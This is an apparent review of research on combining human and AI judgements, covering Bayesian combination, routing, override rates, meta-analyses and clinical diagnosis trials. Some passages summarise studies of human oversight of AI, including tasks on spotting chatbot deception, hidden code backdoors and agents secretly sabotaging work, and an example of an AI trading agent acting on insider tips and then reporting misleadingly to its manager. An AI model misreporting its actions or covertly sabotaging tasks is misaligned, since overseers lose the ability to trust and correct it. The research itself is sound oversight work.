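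Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of photographs labelled by online workers. On the easier set, the people were wrong 4.6% of the time, one of the models 6.1%, and the two combined 2.9%. On a harder set of distorted images, the figures were 10.0%, 11.1% and 6.6%. The method needed the model's probabilities, because when the researchers kept only the model's top label, the combination failed to beat both the people and the model on the easier set. A weighted vote would not have helped either, since with only two voters it follows the one with the larger weight.

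In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) dropped the assumption that human and AI judgements are independent. They also included people's confidence in their answers, which 145 participants rated as low, medium or high. On the most distorted images, these ratings raised the combined accuracy from 73.8% to 74.8%. A clinic could collect such ratings by adding one question to a form.

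Steyvers and colleagues measure success differently from complementarity as defined earlier, because they ask whether a human and a model together outperform both a pair of humans and a pair of models. A less accurate partner could still make the better pair, but only if the gap in accuracy were fairly small. The gap can be larger when the partners' judgements are less correlated, and Steyvers and colleagues estimated a lower correlation between people and models than within either group. If the human is much weaker, the gap is too large even when the correlation is zero.

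Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) later used a simpler formula in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. They combined human and model judgements by logistic regression, a standard way of weighting several inputs to predict an outcome. One of their tasks was to tell a real neuroscience abstract from a copy with altered results. Three versions of the language model Llama 2 were slightly better at this than human experts, yet adding a human improved every team of models they tried. Pairing a model with a human also worked better than pairing it with another model. When they left out how confident each human and model was, teams with a human no longer did reliably better than teams without one.

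Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Yáñez and colleagues deliberately avoided the best models available to them because a human may have nothing to add to a vastly superior model. Their result shows that a less accurate human can help, but it gives little idea of how much human experts would add to the models of late 2026. The odds condition suggests that the gain shrinks as calibrated models become more confident.

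### What the formula takes for granted

Suppose the junior clinician knows only what is in the patient's file, and the model has already extracted all the information in it. Of all patients with such a file, 52% are normal and 44% are mildly impaired, whatever the clinician writes. The formula would still raise the probability of "mildly impaired" to 61%, because it counts the evidence in the file twice. The clinic would then switch from an answer that is right 52% of the time to one that is right 44% of the time.

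Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. If the human and the model see the same data and the model's probabilities are already ideal, the confusion-matrix formula makes those probabilities worse whenever the human's answers are informative. They illustrated the difference with pictures of skin lesions and simulated humans. The best-calibrated image model gave the best combination when the "human" knew only the patient's age, sex and the site of the lesion, but the worst-calibrated version gave the most accurate combination when the "human" was a copy of the image model.

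Even without shared evidence, the same patients may be hard for both the model and the clinician. The clinician's overall accuracy of 50% is then the wrong number to use for a patient the model is unsure about. For the patient at 0.52 and 0.44, switching to the clinician's answer is correct only if the clinician is right more than 37% of the time on patients like this one. A clinician who does very well on easy patients and guesses on borderline ones can have an overall accuracy of 50% and still not exceed 37% on the borderline ones.

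Miscalibration distorts the weights. Kerrigan and colleagues made models more or less confident without changing any of their top answers. As a model became overconfident, the combination's error rate approached the model's own, because the human could no longer change the combined answer. As it became underconfident, the error rate approached the human's. Correct calibration gave a lower error rate than either extreme. On the same set of distorted images, however, Nalisnick and colleagues found that the best-calibrated model never gave the best combination. They attribute this to shared evidence. It therefore seems unwise to rely on calibrating the model alone. A clinic would do better to check the combined probabilities against patients whose true labels it knows.

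The clinic also has to know how accurate the junior clinician is. The limit on the odds is 1.3 for someone who is right 40% of the time and 3 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so a modest error in estimating accuracy changes many decisions. Each request to the senior doctor helps, because it provides a true label to compare with the junior clinician's. But the mediator makes requests mostly for difficult patients, so an estimate based on those patients alone would probably understate the junior clinician's accuracy.

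Kerrigan and colleagues started from reasonable guesses about the human and the model, and needed as few as ten labelled images to fit a useful combination of the two. They could also fit one with no true labels, though this took more human answers. However, they drew each image's human label at random from several workers' answers, so their "human" was a composite. A clinic has to estimate the accuracy of one particular person, who may improve over the year.

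### From assisted human to model alone

People, as well as formulas, can count the same evidence twice. A doctor may take a model's answer as a second opinion even if the model used only test results the doctor has already considered. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls this correlation neglect and works out when it makes assistance harmful.

One of its examples shows how valuable separate evidence can be. A disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and a model each detect 70% of cases and falsely flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the probability of disease is 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient based on separate evidence, the probability is 83%. If they rely on the same evidence and always flag the same patients, it stays at 6.5%, but a doctor who neglects the correlation will act as though it were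 83%.

For its main results, the framework replaces diagnosis with estimating a number, such as a patient's true blood pressure. The loss is the square of the error. The human and the model each average a set of clues drawn from a common pool, and the information overlap, λ, is the share of the model's clues that the human already has. Let P, H and M be the precision of general background knowledge, of the human's clues and of the model's clues. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a higher number means a more reliable estimate. With T = P + H + M, the expected losses are:

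- human alone: 1/(P + H)
- model alone: 1/(P + M)
- human who sees the model's estimate and treats it as independent: 1/T + 2λM/T²

The last term is the penalty for overlap. If λ is below 1/2, the model's estimate helps the human however weak the model is. If λ is above 1/2, the estimate helps only when M exceeds (P + H)(2λ − 1), and below that value the human does better without it. The model alone beats the assisted human when 2λM(P + M) exceeds H(P + H + M). If λ exceeds 1/2 + H/(2(P + H)), the assisted human is never the best choice.

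With P and H both set to 1, the thresholds for the model's precision are:

| Overlap | Human alone is best | Assisted human is best | Model alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | never | up to 5.7 | above 5.7 |
| 0.45 | never | up to 1.5 | above 1.5 |
| 0.67 | up to 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | up to 1 | never | above 1 |

At an overlap of 0.67, a clinic should therefore withhold a model's estimates from the human until the model is about two-thirds as precise as the human, and drop the human soon after the model becomes more precise.

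*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* concludes that automation is inevitable if models keep improving and people's use of them does not. This conclusion also assumes that the clues have normally distributed errors, that the loss is squared error, and that people know exactly how reliable they and the model are but never learn that the two overlap. The framework also keeps the overlap fixed as the model improves, on the grounds that each new model draws more clues from the same accessible pool.

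However, the pool of accessible clues is limited, and the model may exhaust it before reaching the threshold. At an overlap of 0.45, the assisted human remains the best choice if those clues can never give the model a precision above 1.3. If there is no overlap, no threshold exists.

The result holds only under correlation neglect. A human who weighs the model's estimate correctly always does better than the model alone, as long as the human has relevant information that the model lacks. The framework leaves out the cost of that person's time, which could still make automation the better choice.

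A mediator can also weigh the human's and the model's answers itself. In the mediated clinic, the junior clinician commits to a label before the model's answer is introduced, so the clinician's correlation neglect can't affect how the two are combined. The automation result is therefore a stronger argument against showing a model's output to someone who will misuse it than against collecting that person's answer. The mediator still has to account for any overlap in the evidence behind the two answers, or it will count the same evidence twice.

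### Why knowing one's own reliability is not enough

Suppose both the clinician and the model give calibrated probabilities that a patient has a disease. It seems natural to follow whichever is more confident, or to average them. The following invented figures show how both methods can fail:

| Clinician's probability | Model's probability | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
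| 0.7 | 0.7 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 50 | 20 |

Both parties are calibrated. For example, 70 of the 100 patients to whom the clinician gives a probability of 0.7 have the disease. Each party alone is right about 100 of the 150 patients. When they disagree, the party that gives 0.7 is more confident and the average is 0.55, so both rules always diagnose the disease. The rules are right about only 90 patients, fewer than either party alone.

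Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no formula for combining the parties' predictions reliably avoids this problem. Their theorem covers yes-or-no questions on which two or more parties give calibrated probabilities. Any fixed rule that turns those probabilities into an answer will do worse than the least accurate party in some situations, unless it in effect always follows the same party. This can happen because calibration describes each party's predictions taken alone. When one party gives a probability of 0.95, the true frequency may be far from 0.95 among the patients on whom the other party disagrees.

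The theorem has an exception: when a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, following it is always safe. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest having one party decide and the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes. Very high confidence doesn't qualify, though, and a person who feels certain can still be wrong.

Combination methods that work rely either on independence, as the Bayesian combination does, or on data about how the parties behave together. In the example above, a record of past cases would show that only 40% of patients have the disease when the parties disagree. A clinic that used this record would answer "no disease" whenever the parties disagreed and be right about 110 patients, more than either party alone.

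A rule that only chooses between finished answers can do no better than picking the better answer in every case. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* proves that, for yes-or-no questions and the usual measures of loss, averaging probabilities cannot beat that standard either, because the average always lies between the two inputs. Bayes' rule can produce a probability outside that range. For example, if a model gives a diagnosis an 80% probability, and an independent clinician who is right 80% of the time agrees, the combined probability is 94%.

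### Testing whether people know something extra

It is therefore important to find out whether the people in a system have information that the model lacks. Comparing their accuracy with the model's cannot settle this, because a person can have a valuable piece of information and use the rest of their information badly.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a direct test of whether a human uses information that is missing from the recorded data. The test pairs patients whose recorded data are identical and swaps the human's decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If the human knows nothing beyond the recorded data, the swaps should make the decisions neither better nor worse on average. The test repeats the random swaps many times. If the swapped decisions almost never do at least as well as the real ones, the human was probably using something that is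 not in the data.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. They compared doctors' decisions about whom to hospitalise with a standard risk score computed from nine facts such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. They counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment for the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as incorrect if the patient died or was readmitted in that time. The doctors were right 55% of the time and admitted 99% of the patients who needed admission. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of those patients.

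The doctors' decisions added information that the nine facts lacked, even though that comparison makes the doctors look replaceable. No algorithm restricted to those facts could tell apart two patients with identical scores on all nine. Among 1,000 such pairs, there were 44 in which the patients differed in both the doctors' decision and what happened afterwards. The doctors had hospitalised the right patient in 42 of those 44 pairs, compared with about 22 expected by chance.

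A doctor might have learned, for example, that a patient was taking blood thinners, which the score leaves out. Adding that fact to the model's inputs might remove the doctor's advantage, so the test can detect information missing from a particular set of inputs but can't establish that a human will always be needed. It works poorly with rich data such as brain scans, where no two patients match. A clinic could instead pair patients to whom its model gives the same probabilities, to test whether the junior clinician adds anything to that model's output.

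The test also assumes that the human's decision does not alter the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts it to college advisers, whose job is to alter outcomes. It examines whether advisers' actions predict students' later results in ways that administrative data cannot explain. A positive result is necessary but not sufficient to show that advisers use private knowledge to target their help.

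In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) relax the requirement of identical data to make use of private information. They sort cases into groups within which no algorithm of a chosen type can predict the outcome much better than a constant guess. If the human's judgement still correlates with the outcome within a group, they use it to adjust the prediction. On a task of spotting collapsed lungs in X-rays, people were no better than the algorithms on average, but their judgement improved predictions for an identifiable group of nearly 30% of patients, so a clinic could use these groups to decide which patients to show to a human.

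How the clinic uses a person's private knowledge also depends on when the person answers. Nalisnick and colleagues show that a router which assigns each case to the human or the model in advance cannot make full use of information it doesn't have. It can learn that the clinician does well on patients with a certain kind of file, but not that today's patient has just mentioned getting lost on the way home. A mediator that waits for the clinician's label gets at least some of that information through the label, but the clinician then has to see every patient, including those for whom the model is so confident that the label won't affect the decision.

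## How often people are right where models are wrong

How much a junior clinician can help depends on the opportunity, the share of cases in which the human is right and the model wrong. Its mirror image is the share of cases in which the human is wrong and the model is right, which Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the risk. They measured both on 3,957 questions, using small committees of people and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the company Anthropic:

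| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| Humans wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

Now imagine a perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either side has it. It fails only when both sides are wrong, so here it would be right 78.0% of the time. The three accuracies are:

- perfect router: both right + opportunity + risk
- model alone: both right + risk
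- human alone: both right + opportunity

The perfect router therefore beats the model by the opportunity and the human by the risk. Its gain over the better of the two is the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. Here the model is better, with 65.3% accuracy against the human's 62.5%, and a router could add at most 12.7 points.

A large opportunity therefore doesn't justify a combined system by itself. If the risk is close to zero, the human alone does almost as well as the perfect router, and the clinic could drop the model.

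If people's mistakes had been independent of the model's, people would have been right and the model wrong on 21.7% of the questions (62.5% × 34.7%). The actual figure is nine percentage points lower because people and the model tended to fail on the same questions.

### Two sets of measurements

Shi and colleagues chose tasks that resemble overseeing AI. Raters decided whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Other questions tested reasoning or factual knowledge. The 416 raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Three of them answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

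A committee of three is usually more accurate than one person, but the clinic has only one junior clinician. On the largest set of questions, which covers cultural knowledge, single raters were right 60.2% of the time and committees 71.0%. But a perfect router would have reached 82.1% with single raters and 83.7% with committees, so one person was enough for most of the possible gain on those questions.

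A less accurate partner can add more to a model than a more accurate one. Shi and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was slightly more accurate than the human committees. But its errors had a correlation of 0.60 with Sonnet's, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two always fail together, compared with 0.41 between people and models. On the questions set aside for testing, a perfect router would have reached 74.9% accuracy with the two models and 78.1% to 79.1% with the committees and one model. The committees also corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight question sets.

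The 12.7% comes from tasks that are hard for models. Shi and colleagues considered more than forty sets of questions and kept only those on which a screening model was right less than 70% of the time. They rejected sets most often because the model did too well. On a test of finding hidden backdoors in code, for example, it scored 95.8%, so the opportunity there could not have exceeded 4.2%, however good the people were. Neither Sonnet 4.6 nor Gemini 3 Flash is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the opportunity may already be smaller on the same questions. But specialists might have corrected more mistakes than the online raters did.

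*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) reported a smaller opportunity. It compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with about 420 raters who were not experts in the subjects. The humans were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of 1,586 questions. On the test questions, the model scored 68.9% and the humans 49.9%, which puts the risk, that the model is right and the human wrong, at about 28%.

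The two studies don't show that the opportunity is growing, because Xu and colleagues looked for tasks on which the model was much better than laypeople, whereas Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which a model still made many mistakes. Xu and colleagues also let raters use the web and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so some of the "human" answers may have come partly from a model. That would make human and model errors look more alike than they are.

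### What real routers recovered

Unlike a perfect router, a real one has to guess who is right, usually from how confident each side is. Shi and colleagues measured the models' confidence in two ways: by asking the models to state it, and by sampling five answers to each question and checking how much the answers agreed. They then tried three rules: choosing the more confident side, turning to the humans when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and using both sides' confidence to predict which was right.

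Across 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, rescaling method and human–model pairing, the routers did 0.3 points worse on average than the better of the human and the model. This estimate is generous because it uses the rule that did best on the test questions for each combination.

Some routers did help. When Shi and colleagues measured confidence by agreement, the best routing rule for Sonnet and unassisted raters added 0.9 points out of a possible 12.1 across all the test questions. On factual questions that call for a web search, it added 5.0 out of a possible 10.0.

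Xu and colleagues' best router reached 69.3%, 0.4 points higher than the model alone. All their routers used the model's answer on at least 93% of questions. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small, so its result is compatible with no gain.

### Why confidence picks the wrong cases

A router improves on the model only if, among the questions it gives to humans, there are more that only the humans get right than that only the model gets right. In Shi and colleagues' data, exactly one side was right on 28.2% of questions, and the humans were right on 45% of those. In Xu and colleagues' data, the humans were right on only about a quarter of such questions. A router that sent random questions to the humans would therefore be less accurate than the model alone in both studies.

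A model's low confidence suggests that it may be wrong, but people may be wrong too, so whether it is a good reason to ask them depends on the kind of question. Shi and colleagues looked at questions on which no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. Among those about cultural knowledge, only the humans were right on 33 and only Sonnet was right on 17. Among the reasoning puzzles, only the humans were right on 11 and only Sonnet was right on 17.

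A model's confidence is also only a rough guide to whether it is right. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time and Gemini's about 68%, where chance would give 50%. For the human committees, with agreement among raters as the measure of confidence, the figure was 64%. Calibration helps little because rescaling the scores mostly leaves their order unchanged.

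The rule that predicts whether the humans or the model is right chose Gemini every time, so it missed all 418 mistakes that the humans could have corrected. With Sonnet, it sent 83 more questions to the humans than the simple comparison of confidence did, which corrected 17 errors and introduced 16 new ones.

The worst cases are those in which a model is confidently wrong. On Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, every confidence measure performed close to chance. In one task, which was to spot AI agents secretly sabotaging their work, the model was wrong about 40% of the time while its confidence stayed high. In Shi and colleagues' household-robot task, the committee rightly refused 39 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted in all five of its answers. The rule that compares confidence kept the model's answer each time because ties went to the model. A router based on confidence is least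 likely to send such mistakes for a second opinion, even though they are the ones on which a clinic would most want it.

### Other ways to tell who is right

Shi and colleagues read through the disagreements and found some patterns. Most of the cultural questions listed several statements, exactly one of which was true. When Sonnet marked more than one as true, the humans were right and Sonnet wrong on 96 questions, while Sonnet was right and the humans wrong on 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one, Sonnet was right and the humans wrong on 133, and the opposite was true on 20. A router that gave the humans only the questions where Sonnet marked more than one statement as true would have added 73 correct answers out of 1,227, or about six percentage points.

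However, this rule comes from looking at the results afterwards, and it may reflect how the question set was built more than what people know about culture. Telling the model that usually only one statement is true might fix many of the same mistakes without a human.

In the robot task, some of the measured opportunity may also reflect a badly set threshold in the model rather than knowledge that only people have. On instructions that named specific objects and actions, the humans refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that the humans accepted. But the humans also refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused one that the humans accepted. The humans were more willing to refuse in general, so a more cautious setting for the model could probably recover part of their advantage.

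Shi and colleagues also trained a router directly on records of who had been right, using Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model whose internal workings they could inspect. It sent 95.8% of questions to the humans. On the rest, it kept 36 right answers from the model and lost 23 from the humans, a net gain of only 13 over always choosing the humans.

In a final test, a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, read each question and decided whether to answer it or pass it to a human. Its instructions described what people had done well in Xu and colleagues' study. This system scored about one point below the model alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Switching between two versions of the instructions changed whether the human or the model got the puzzle for 20 of 54 logic puzzles. In its explanations, the model described the same puzzle as careful step-by-step work when it passed it to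 a human and as formal reasoning when it kept it.

### When the model judges its own answer

A model that chooses between its own answer and a person's may favour its own. The greedy rule does so by design, because it scores both answers with the model's probabilities.

A language model that compares two written answers could have a less visible bias, because whatever led it to the wrong answer may also make the right one look wrong. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, an AI trading agent buys shares after receiving insider tips, then sends its manager a report that mentions the tips but says it did not act directly on them. The reference answer is that the report is not deceptive, since it discloses the tips, and all three unassisted raters agreed. Sonnet and Gemini both called it deceptive. Either model would probably have overruled the raters if it had been the mediator.

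The GPT-5.4-mini router does not test for this bias, because it received only the question and never compared its answer with a human's. Using a different model as the mediator should help somewhat, but the correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors suggests the second model would often make the same mistakes as the first.

### How assistance reduces the opportunity

Both studies also tried to improve the human answers by giving raters help from a model. In one of Shi and colleagues' methods, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short explanation. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

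Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the first method and 64.5% with the second. But the raters' answers became more like the models'. With the first method, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. This reduced the opportunity from 12.7% to about 7%. The second method had a similar effect with Gemini. Shi and colleagues did not assign raters to the methods at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

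The list of possible answers rarely helped raters notice when the model's top answer was wrong, which was its purpose. When the top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in the deception task and 16% in the task about users' preferences. In the insider-trading example, the three assisted raters saw arguments for both answers, and all wrongly chose "deceptive". They were less confident than the unassisted raters who had been right. A router that sends questions to humans when the model's confidence is low would have sent them this one. That would have produced the right answer with the unassisted raters but the wrong one with the assisted raters.

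Xu and colleagues gave raters the model's two most likely answers on questions where the model was least confident. The raters' individual accuracy on the 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from questions the model answered correctly, where raters gained 17.4 points. They gained 5.3 points on the questions it got wrong, which could be due to chance.

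Dividing questions into parts helped with long reading passages but failed on deception, where none of the final answers were right. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced smaller questions about gardening and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

### Pooling answers instead of choosing between them

The strongest evidence that a less accurate human can improve a model's answers comes from medicine. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. They had 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians, and asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most likely diagnoses in each case.

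Each diagnosis got one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for the physician or model that gave it. Adding up the points produced a joint list without any attempt to work out who was right. Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists sarcoidosis first and tuberculosis second, while a model with a weight of 1.2 lists lymphoma first and sarcoidosis second. Sarcoidosis gets 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 points, lymphoma 1.2 and tuberculosis 0.5. The physician has moved sarcoidosis, the model's second choice, to the top of the joint list, even though the model has more weight.

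Zöller and colleagues set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. A right answer raised a participant's weight more when others were wrong. With one physician and one model, a participant gains half a point for being right alone and nothing when both are right. The physicians' weight therefore grows with the cases only they get right (the opportunity), and the model's weight grows with the cases only it gets right (the risk). All physicians shared one weight because many had seen only a few cases.

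Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Yet adding one physician improved all five, and adding more physicians improved them further. The article shows the gains only in charts, but it reports that they were largest for the weakest model and smallest for the best. The Max Planck Society's *Collective intelligence makes fewer diagnostic errors* describes an earlier study of 1,333 cases from the same platform, without language models, in which pooling diagnoses raised accuracy from 46% for one diagnostician to 76% for ten.

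Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. Individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of the cases a model had missed. Multiplying these figures gives the share of all cases in which a physician was right and a model was wrong, roughly 10% to 20%. This is similar to the share in the 2026 studies, or somewhat larger.

Pooling could make more use of the cases where physicians were right and models were wrong because there are so many possible diagnoses. The medical dictionary that Zöller and colleagues used to match answers has more than 83,000 entries for disorders. As with the Bayesian rule, mistakes spread over many labels seldom coincide, so points collect on the right answer. Physicians and models agreed on a wrong first choice less often than models agreed with each other. On a yes-or-no question, any two wrong answers are the same,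 and a disagreement doesn't show who is right. The Max Planck Society's press release on the study, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, says that the advantage is greatest for open-ended questions.

A list can also hold more than one answer. If success means that the right diagnosis appears among the top five, the physician's first choice can be added without replacing the model's. The junior clinician in the Alzheimer's clinic has to give one of three labels, so pooling answers is much less useful there.

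Zöller and colleagues consider the gains they measured an upper limit on gains in practice, because the platform's editors may have chosen cases for their teaching value and left out many routine ones. Newer models have also replaced all five they tested. Since the best of the five gained least, a physician would probably add less to a current model. However, the method also worked with medical students, who were less accurate than the physicians, which is encouraging for clinical use.

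### Asking a second person

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different procedure for questions with only two possible answers. A person and a model answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person decides. The paper simulated this with more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and recognising faked videos. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets than letting a person decide after seeing the model's advice, by 4.45 points overall.

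The choice of second person matters a great deal. In five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues could sort people by how well they did without AI. People from the bottom third did 17 points better when someone from the top third settled their disagreements with the model than when they had the model's advice. In a clinic, this would mean calling a senior doctor whenever a junior clinician and the model disagree. But people and the model disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, which may be more than a senior doctor has time for.

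With an ordinary second person, the procedure is, on these averages, only about as accurate as the model alone. On average, the first person was right and the model wrong in 13% of cases, and the reverse was true in 21%. The second person backed the first in 47% of the cases where only the first person was right, which corrects the model on about 6% of all cases. But the second person also rejected the model in 29% of the cases where only the model was right, which introduces errors in about 6% of all cases and cancels the gain.

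## What happens when a person sees the model's answer and decides

The combination methods described so far use a rule to make the final choice. In practice, a person usually sees the model's answer and decides whether to override it. That person makes the system more accurate than the model alone only if they correct the model's errors more often than they override its right answers.

Let a be the model's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the person replaces with the right answer, and s the share of its right answers that the person replaces with a wrong one. Then

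change in accuracy = c(1 − a) − s·a.

Suppose a clinician corrects 40% of a model's errors and spoils only 3% of its right answers. For every 1,000 patients, the results are:

| Model's accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 of 200 | 24 of 800 | +5.6 points |
| 90% | 40 of 100 | 27 of 900 | +1.3 points |
| 95% | 20 of 50 | 28.5 of 950 | −0.85 points |
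| 99% | 4 of 10 | 29.7 of 990 | −2.57 points |

The clinician is equally skilled in every row, but a more accurate model leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. If the clinician corrects a share c of the model's errors and spoils a share s of its right answers, they stop helping once the model's accuracy passes c/(c + s), which is 93% here. To improve on a model with accuracy a, a person's correction rate must be more than a/(1 − a) times their spoiling rate. That is 4 times for an 80% accurate model, 19 times at 95% and 99 times at 99%. This clinician's correction rate is about 13 times their spoiling rate.

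In a real clinic, the two rates would probably change with the model. People who have watched a model do well may override it less, both when it is right and when it is wrong. A very good model's few errors may also be harder to notice.

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead that every error the clinician corrects is a missed case of dementia, which carries the eight-point penalty used earlier, and that every correct answer they change becomes a false alarm, which carries a one-point penalty. With the 95% accurate model, the clinician then removes 160 penalty points per 1,000 patients and adds 28.5. A clinic with a very accurate model might therefore let clinicians change its answer only to "at risk".

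### What experiments find on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scales, the paper converted all 370 results to Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

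In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the model's output, which partly explains the split. Someone who is better than the model can always match their own score by ignoring it and can improve on that score by using its answers well, while someone who is worse can be sure of matching the model's score only by always following it.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for every task. People were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI when spotting fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI when identifying birds. The override formula implies that participants changed at least 5% of the AI's right answers about hotel reviews to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its errors. With the birds, they must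 have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a model.

The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, as in diagnosis. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the person and the model together did slightly better than either alone, though the gain of 0.19 could be due to chance.

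All these experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, before any current model existed, and most did not involve generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. As of October 2026, human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without eight outliers. The three researchers personally checked only small samples of the agents' work.

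The newer result weakens the explanation that the losses came from older, cruder AI. But the analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so it still lags behind the models of late 2026. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled separate parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) review the 74 studies in the 2024 analysis and object that most of the experiments gave people no way to find out when the AI was reliable. In a typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the correct answers as they went along.

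The combination beat the better party by 0.12 with such feedback and fell short by 0.17 without it. The estimated difference is 0.34, with a 95% credible interval from −0.01 to 0.69, so Berger and colleagues call the evidence tentative. The contrast was larger in studies where the AI also explained its answers, with +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. They conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check the AI's reliability against outcomes.

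None of the ten studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. Most also reported only average performance over a whole session, which would hide any improvement along the way and could make feedback look less useful than it is. Berger and colleagues add that feedback works only when it is accurate and prompt and the cases contain clues people can learn to use.

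These conditions are hard to meet in the Alzheimer's clinic, where it may take years to learn whether a diagnosis was right. The junior clinician could learn from the senior doctor's labels, but only if the clinic passes them on, and they cover mainly the patients the mediator classed as difficult. For other patients, the junior clinician gets no feedback, like the participants in the studies that provided none.

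### Doctors with and without a model

The best-known trial of this in medicine is now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors worked through complex written cases, some with their usual reference sources and others with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

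*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial did not measure why the doctors gained so little from a model that outperformed them. They may have prompted it badly, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. The same model did help in another trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*. In that trial, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about managing patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with only conventional resources.

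Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same diagnostic cases as Goh and colleagues but changed how doctors worked with the model. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, list where its analysis agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and comment on each diagnosis. The seventy doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and then saw the model's analysis, and 85% when they saw the analysis first. The model alone averaged 87% in the detailed results, while the article's summary gives 90%.

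Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the earlier trial to this tailoring, since the model's own score had hardly changed. That is plausible, but 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one.

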